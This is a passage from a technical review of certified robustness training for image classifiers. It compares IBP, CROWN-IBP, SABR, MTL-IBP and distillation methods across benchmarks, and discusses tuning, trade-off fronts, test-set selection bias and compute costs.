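| IBP | 98.19%, 92.88% | 93.16%, 81.81% | 11.1 points |
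| SABR | 98.41%, 92.62% | 97.33%, 90.87% | 1.8 points |
| MTL-IBP | 98.41%, 92.49% | 98.39%, 91.45% | 1.0 point |

MTL-IBP leads IBP by 9.6 points with the older code but trails it by 0.4 points with CTBENCH, which shows how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the faults in batch normalisation, because the code and the settings changed together. The settings seem to matter more than those faults. If the changing batch normalisation statistics were the main problem, MTL-IBP should have gained the most from the correction, but it gained the least.

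De Palma and colleagues can also fairly object to the IBP row. They designed their settings for their own losses on CNN7 and took IBP's main results from Shi and colleagues, whose network certified 93.10% of the MNIST images at this radius. The 81.81% therefore shows how badly IBP can do with unsuitable settings, and their paper did not rely on it as a baseline.

The order on the CTBENCH side of the table is not reliable either, because MTL-IBP is last there but first in a separate analysis of CNN5 on MNIST at 0.3. In that analysis, Mao, Balauca and Vechev count 771 uncertified images for IBP, 793 for SABR and 746 for MTL-IBP, which correspond to certified accuracies of 92.29%, 92.07% and 92.54%. These results must come from different networks or a different verification run than those in the table.

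A direct test of the second fault would be to train MTL-IBP several times each with fixed and with changing statistics, keeping all other settings the same. At 8/255, where the spread for MTL-IBP is about 0.2 points, a few runs of each kind could detect an effect of half a point.

### Similar scores from different images

Two methods with the same certified accuracy need not certify the same images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev counted how many of the six CIFAR-10 networks succeed on each test image:

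| Radius | Certified by none | By one to five | By all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 3,339 | 4,311 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 2,526 | 2,268 |

If the six networks failed independently, all six would certify only 18 images at 8/255. They clearly tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Images that are hard for one architecture also tend to be hard for others. Of the 620 MNIST images that the IBP-trained CNN7 could not certify at 0.3, the IBP-trained CNN5 also failed on 526.

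A quarter of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 have certificates from some of the six networks but not others, even though most of the networks certify nearly the same total. Together the networks certify 47.9% of the test images, while the best single network certifies 35.4%. A user could not simply combine them, because two networks might certify different classes for the same image and the correct label is unknown in practice. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the training method, since two networks trained with the same method but different seeds may disagree too. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest a curriculum that introduces images in order of difficulty, but they did not test it.

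### Responses

Kaulen and colleagues credit CTBENCH with showing that certified training gives stronger guarantees when researchers tune it systematically and implement it consistently. They ran their own search over four of the methods and confirm that certified accuracies at 8/255 are about the same. However, they find much smaller differences in natural accuracy than CTBENCH reported, and object that CTBENCH often favoured certified accuracy over natural accuracy. On TinyImageNet they found settings with which SABR is comparable to MTL-IBP, so SABR's weak result in CTBENCH was due to tuning.

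Since the conference, α,β-CROWN has replaced MN-BaB as CTBENCH's default verifier, though the old verification code remains available for historical comparisons. According to the documentation, Mao, Balauca and Vechev do not expect the newer software environment to reproduce the paper's figures exactly, but their test runs gave "on-par" results. They have also released the trained networks, each with a file of the settings used.

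## 2026: comparing whole trade-off curves and tuning without the test set

CTBENCH trained every method with the same code, but it still reported one main network per method and setting. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single network shows only one of the compromises a method can offer between natural and certified accuracy. For their ICML 2026 paper, they searched for the whole range of good compromises with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, did much better than in most earlier comparisons, and at 8/255 plain IBP came close to the newer ones. However, they chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice that they themselves criticise.

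### Why one setting cannot rank two methods

Suppose that two methods have three sensible settings each, with these natural and certified accuracies:

| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours natural accuracy | 80%, 62% | 79%, 61% |
| Balanced | 78%, 64% | 77%, 63% |
| Favours certified accuracy | 74%, 65% | 72%, 64.5% |

Method A is better than method B in every row. But if A's paper reports only the first setting and B's paper reports only the last, B appears to beat A by 2.5 points of certified accuracy. If the settings are swapped, B appears to beat A by five points of natural accuracy.

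One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both accuracies and better in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates. In the example, the joint front of the two methods consists of A's three networks. The fronts of real methods can cross, and then the better method depends on how much natural accuracy a user will give up for higher certified accuracy.

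This problem occurs in the published results for MTL-IBP at 2/255. CTBENCH's network has higher certified accuracy but lower natural accuracy than De Palma and colleagues' original, so neither network dominates the other.

Some earlier papers had used trade-off curves. Zhang and colleagues varied kappa for two methods in 2019, and Nurlanov et al. judged their own method by such curves in *Adaptive Certified Training*. Kaulen and colleagues tuned nearly all the settings of each method together and gave every method the same number of trials.

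### 300 training runs per method

The search uses Bayesian optimisation. It trains networks with ten random settings and fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then trains with the setting predicted to give the largest improvement, updates the model and repeats.

"Improvement" here means how much the area dominated by the front grows, with both accuracies written as fractions. In the example, method A's front dominates an area of 0.519. A new network at 79% and 63.5% would add 0.00015, and one at 81% and 64% would add 0.0068. The search therefore favors large steps beyond the front over filling small gaps within it.

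Kaulen and colleagues ran the search three times per method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run, and merged the results. Every trial trained a complete CNN7. The search tuned 12 to 14 hyperparameters, including the learning rate, optimiser, warm-up and ramp-up lengths, training radius and method-specific weights. CTBENCH had needed up to 250 trials for a single setting per method, so the budgets are similar.

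A complete verifier is too slow to run on 300 networks, so during the search Kaulen and colleagues counted only the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. They also steered the search away from networks of little interest, such as those below 60% natural or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. Finally, they grouped near-identical networks on the front and ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on one from each group, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

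The fast verifiers are a good substitute for complete verification at 8/255 but a doubtful one at smaller radii. Kaulen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between certified accuracies from the fast and complete verifiers on the final fronts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was at least 0.84 for every method at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet. These figures come from 7 to 13 similar networks, so they probably understate the agreement over all 300. Still, the search may have missed networks that only branch and bound can certify, the kind that made MTL-IBP successful at 2/255.

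### Gains at small radii

For comparison with CTBENCH, Kaulen and colleagues picked one network from each front. The table gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Method | CIFAR-10 2/255, CTBENCH | CIFAR-10 2/255, new | TinyImageNet, CTBENCH | TinyImageNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
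| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

All eight new networks dominate their CTBENCH counterparts. CROWN-IBP gains most on CIFAR-10, where Kaulen and colleagues report nearly six points more natural accuracy than the best earlier result. Another network on the same front matches CTBENCH's certified accuracy of 57.11% with ten points more natural accuracy. The verifier cannot account for the gains in natural accuracy, which is measured without one. Nor can it account for the higher certified accuracy of 60.94%, because no verifier could have certified CTBENCH's network above 57.28%, its accuracy under attack.

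SABR's front at 2/255 also includes a network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, 2.7 and 1.3 points higher than the original SABR result.

On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues describe MTL-IBP's gain as about two points in both accuracies, but the table shows larger gains of 3.8 and 2.9 points over CTBENCH. Much of SABR's very large gain comes from CTBENCH's weak baseline. The new SABR network is only 3.4 and 1.6 points better than the one De Palma and colleagues retuned.

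CTBENCH's networks at small radii are below the front, so its search missed better settings. Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBENCH for tuning to one trade-off, but that does not explain the table's results. A network tuned well for certified accuracy would be at one end of the front, where no other network dominates it.

Differences in code are an unlikely explanation. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published settings with their own library and got similar results at 2/255. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 2.3 points lower than published, perhaps partly because they checked the network with CROWN alone. For SABR and MTL-IBP, they also kept the older treatment of batch normalisation, which lets the statistics change between loss terms. The gains at small radii therefore did not require CTBENCH's correction, though the correction might add to them.

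### All four methods at 8/255

At the larger radius, all four methods contribute to the joint front. None of these networks dominates another:

| Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43% | 28.72% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82% | 32.55% |
| SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 51.87% | 35.74% |

In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP still had 5.8 points more natural accuracy than IBP at this radius, with about the same certified accuracy. The new IBP front includes one network with 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy, and another with 52.59% and 35.09%. MTL-IBP has 54.18% and 35.27%, so its advantage in natural accuracy is now between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Better tuning of IBP therefore removed roughly half of the advantage or more.

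Kaulen and colleagues also call IBP state of the art at 8/255 for users who want high natural accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker. De Palma and colleagues had published an MTL-IBP network with 57.15% natural and 33.84% certified accuracy, which beats the IBP network in the middle of the new front on both measures (56.87% and 32.83%). IBP's lead is therefore plausible only at natural accuracies around 60% and above. Even there, the search may have put MTL-IBP at a disadvantage. With a small weight on the IBP loss, MTL-IBP produces accurate networks that verifiers using little compute can hardly certify, and the search rejected networks below 25% certified accuracy.

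The search did not beat every earlier result at this radius. CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, at 54.28% and 35.41%, is slightly better in both accuracies than the network chosen for comparison. SABR's front reaches at most 34.96% certified accuracy, below the original paper's 35.13%. The search range is a likely reason. Kaulen and colleagues write that it covers all values from the literature, but it stops at 0.5 for $\lambda$, the relative size of SABR's small box, and the original network used 0.7. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy in the search has a $\lambda$ of exactly 0.5, so a wider range would probably have led to a higher value.

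On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy. The best result in CTBENCH was 93.95%, from TAPS, a difference of five images. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based methods have reached their limit on this benchmark and ask readers to treat small improvements with caution.

### Which settings mattered

Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA to find out which settings affect the results most. It fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings, then attributes a share of the variance in the predictions to each setting. A setting looks more important if the search varies it over a wider range.

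Kappa, the weight on the ordinary loss, was among the most important settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP. The 2018 recipe lowered it during ramp-up, but Shi and colleagues dropped the ordinary loss, as did CTBENCH for its tuned IBP networks. The following table shows three networks from each IBP front on CIFAR-10. It assumes that the published final kappas are fractions of the starting values, as the description of the search implies.

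| Test radius | Natural, certified accuracy | Kappa, start to end | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.26%, 54.29% | 0.98 to 0.89 | 2.5/255 |
| 2/255 | 71.40%, 55.54% | 0.77 to 0.51 | 2.05/255 |
| 2/255 | 69.18%, 55.99% | 0.26 to 0.18 | 2/255 |
| 8/255 | 62.20%, 28.33% | 0.96 to 0.72 | 8.1/255 |
| 8/255 | 56.87%, 32.83% | 0.70 to 0.50 | 8/255 |
| 8/255 | 50.98%, 35.35% | 0.71 to 0.46 | 11.7/255 |

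Natural accuracy is higher when the ordinary loss has more weight. The network in the last row was trained with almost half of the weight on the ordinary loss, yet it certifies slightly more images than CTBENCH's IBP network, which used no ordinary loss, and its natural accuracy is 2.5 points higher. Its larger training radius may compensate for the lower weight on the certified loss. Shi and colleagues had found little benefit from a training radius 10% above the test radius, but they did not combine it with ordinary loss.

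Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the *transition* of kappa is crucial. Their results show that the ordinary loss matters, but they did not compare a falling kappa with a constant one. In several of the best networks kappa hardly falls, so a constant value might work as well. CTBENCH allowed a constant weight, but only up to 30%, which is less than most of the networks in the table use.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ended CROWN-IBP training with beta, the weight on the tighter bounds, at 1 for radius 2/255 and at 0 for 8/255. The CROWN-IBP results support this choice, since the best networks ended with beta at or near 1 at 2/255 and close to 0 at 8/255. CTBENCH kept the tighter bounds until the end at both radii, which may be one reason for its weak CROWN-IBP result at 8/255.

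For the newer methods, the search selected settings that use much less interval arithmetic at small radii than earlier papers used. SABR's 81.96% network has a $\lambda$ of 0.012, compared with 0.1 in the original paper. MTL-IBP's best compromise at 2/255 gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.002, which is half of De Palma and colleagues' value and a fifth of CTBENCH's. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP weight and SABR's $\lambda$ both ended at or near 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, so even smaller values might be better.

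### Tuning on the test images

A test set is meant to measure how well a network will do on new images. Someone who tries 300 settings and keeps those with the best test results is partly selecting for luck, so the results look too good. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

Kaulen and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, but chose the settings on a held-out 20% of the training images, picked at random, and then evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated the others for all four methods. The main text says this was always the case, but the appendix says "almost always" for 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated" performance.

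The experiment does not establish this, because the two groups of networks may have had different amounts of training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and setting aside 20% leaves 40,000. Kaulen and colleagues do not state in the paper whether they retrained with the chosen settings on all 50,000. The code example in *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University library they released with their search procedure, tests a network straight from the search without retraining. If they did the same in the experiment, the smaller training set would lower both accuracies even if tuning on the test set did no harm.

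A front chosen on the test images is also almost certain to look better on those images. The size of the gap matters, but the paper shows it only in plots and gives no numbers. A rough calculation suggests that luck with the test images accounts for less than one percentage point. Suppose that all 300 settings were equally good and that any two of the networks disagreed on 10% of the 10,000 test images. The network with the best test score would then look about 0.6 points better than it is. In reality, many of the 300 settings are clearly worse than the best, so fewer networks could come out ahead by luck.

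In their partial check with held-out images, De Palma and colleagues avoided the problem with the training data by retraining on the full training set after choosing the loss weight. A clean experiment would retrain all the validation-tuned settings on the full 50,000 images, with several seeds for each.

The random seed can also affect which settings reach the front, because the search trains each setting only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 settings at 2/255 with three seeds, some averages dominated others, so these settings no longer formed a front. They respond that they count only differences above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw. This threshold is too low for comparing single runs, because with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs of the same setting differ by more than 0.5 points almost half of the time. CROWN-IBP's gains of several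 points are too large for the seed to explain, but MTL-IBP's gain of 0.13 points in certified accuracy over CTBENCH at 2/255 is not evidence of an improvement.

The software makes it easy to tune with or without the test set. The example in version 1.0.0 of the library, from October 2026, uses a separate validation set. The tuning tutorial for CTRAIN passes the MNIST test images to the search as validation images, then reports the chosen network's accuracy on the same test set.

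### Twenty months on one graphics card

The searches for the four methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet took about 7,500 hours on Nvidia H100 cards, and complete verification took another 7,200. A single card would need about 20 months to do both. These figures exclude MNIST, the other architectures and the repeated searches with a validation set.

Verification is the easier part to shorten. At 2/255, verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7. A tenfold shorter limit cannot save more than a factor of ten, because no run becomes more than ten times shorter. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get an accurate front, which cut the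 time by roughly half.

Shortening the search does more damage than cutting back on verification. Fifty trials per seed were often enough for a good approximation, but for SABR on TinyImageNet the dominated area grew by another 7% between trials 50 and 75. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend cutting back on verification first. They acknowledge that fair evaluation may restrict this research to groups with large computing centres, and want the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

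Someone who already has good settings can save compute by varying just one of them. In an additional experiment, Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma and colleagues' settings for MTL-IBP and varied only the weight on the IBP loss, over 20 values. The full search was only competitive with this sweep at 8/255 and did somewhat better at 2/255. At the average GPU time per trial at 2/255, 20 runs would take about 16 GPU-hours, compared with 237 for the search. But the sweep relies on earlier expert tuning, and it would not have revealed how much better tuning could improve CROWN-IBP.

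Anyone checking the results independently faces the same costs. In the summer of 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to reproduce papers from the conference with coding agents and offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 who applied. Even if an H100 cost only a dollar an hour, $20 would not quite pay for verifying one of the MTL-IBP networks with the short limit. Volunteers could still check part of the result, because RWTH Aachen University provides the networks from the final fronts for download. They could measure the networks' natural accuracy very quickly and run a verifier on a sample of a few hundred images.

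### Newer methods that learn from a teacher

Two other papers from 2026 improve certified training through distillation, in which a network learns partly from the outputs of a teacher network. Both use a teacher trained on attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's activations before the last layer differ from the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a loss that trains the student's class probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's on the unperturbed image.

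The next table compares them with networks from the 2026 fronts. The CC-Dist figures are means over six runs, and the others come from single networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96%, 64.11% | 54.93%, 34.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
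| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

At 2/255, none of the four dominates another. CC-Dist dominates the SABR network in the other two columns. Its lead is clear in natural accuracy on TinyImageNet but is about a quarter of a point or less at 8/255. Its results are also the most trustworthy here because they are averaged over six runs and so don't depend on a lucky seed. Distillation added 1.8 points of natural accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 over plain CC-IBP, which De Palma also ran six times. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy was within the margin of error.

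De Palma's other baselines support the view that SABR's earlier deficit on TinyImageNet came from tuning. Over four runs each, SABR averaged 41.13% natural and 26.46% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP averaged 41.20% and 26.37%.

Melis and colleagues still compare single settings, and took most of the competing results from CTBENCH. They claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on every benchmark. That claim does not hold on TinyImageNet, where the new MTL-IBP trade-off curve includes a network with 2.5 points more certified accuracy and 0.3 points less natural accuracy.

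Melis and colleagues also report in their abstract that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist-style distillation by up to 5.40 points in certified accuracy. This figure comes from their own CC-Dist run at 2/255, which used their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. That run reached 59.80%, while De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Compared with De Palma's mean results, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about 0.7 points higher and its natural accuracy is 2.4 points lower.
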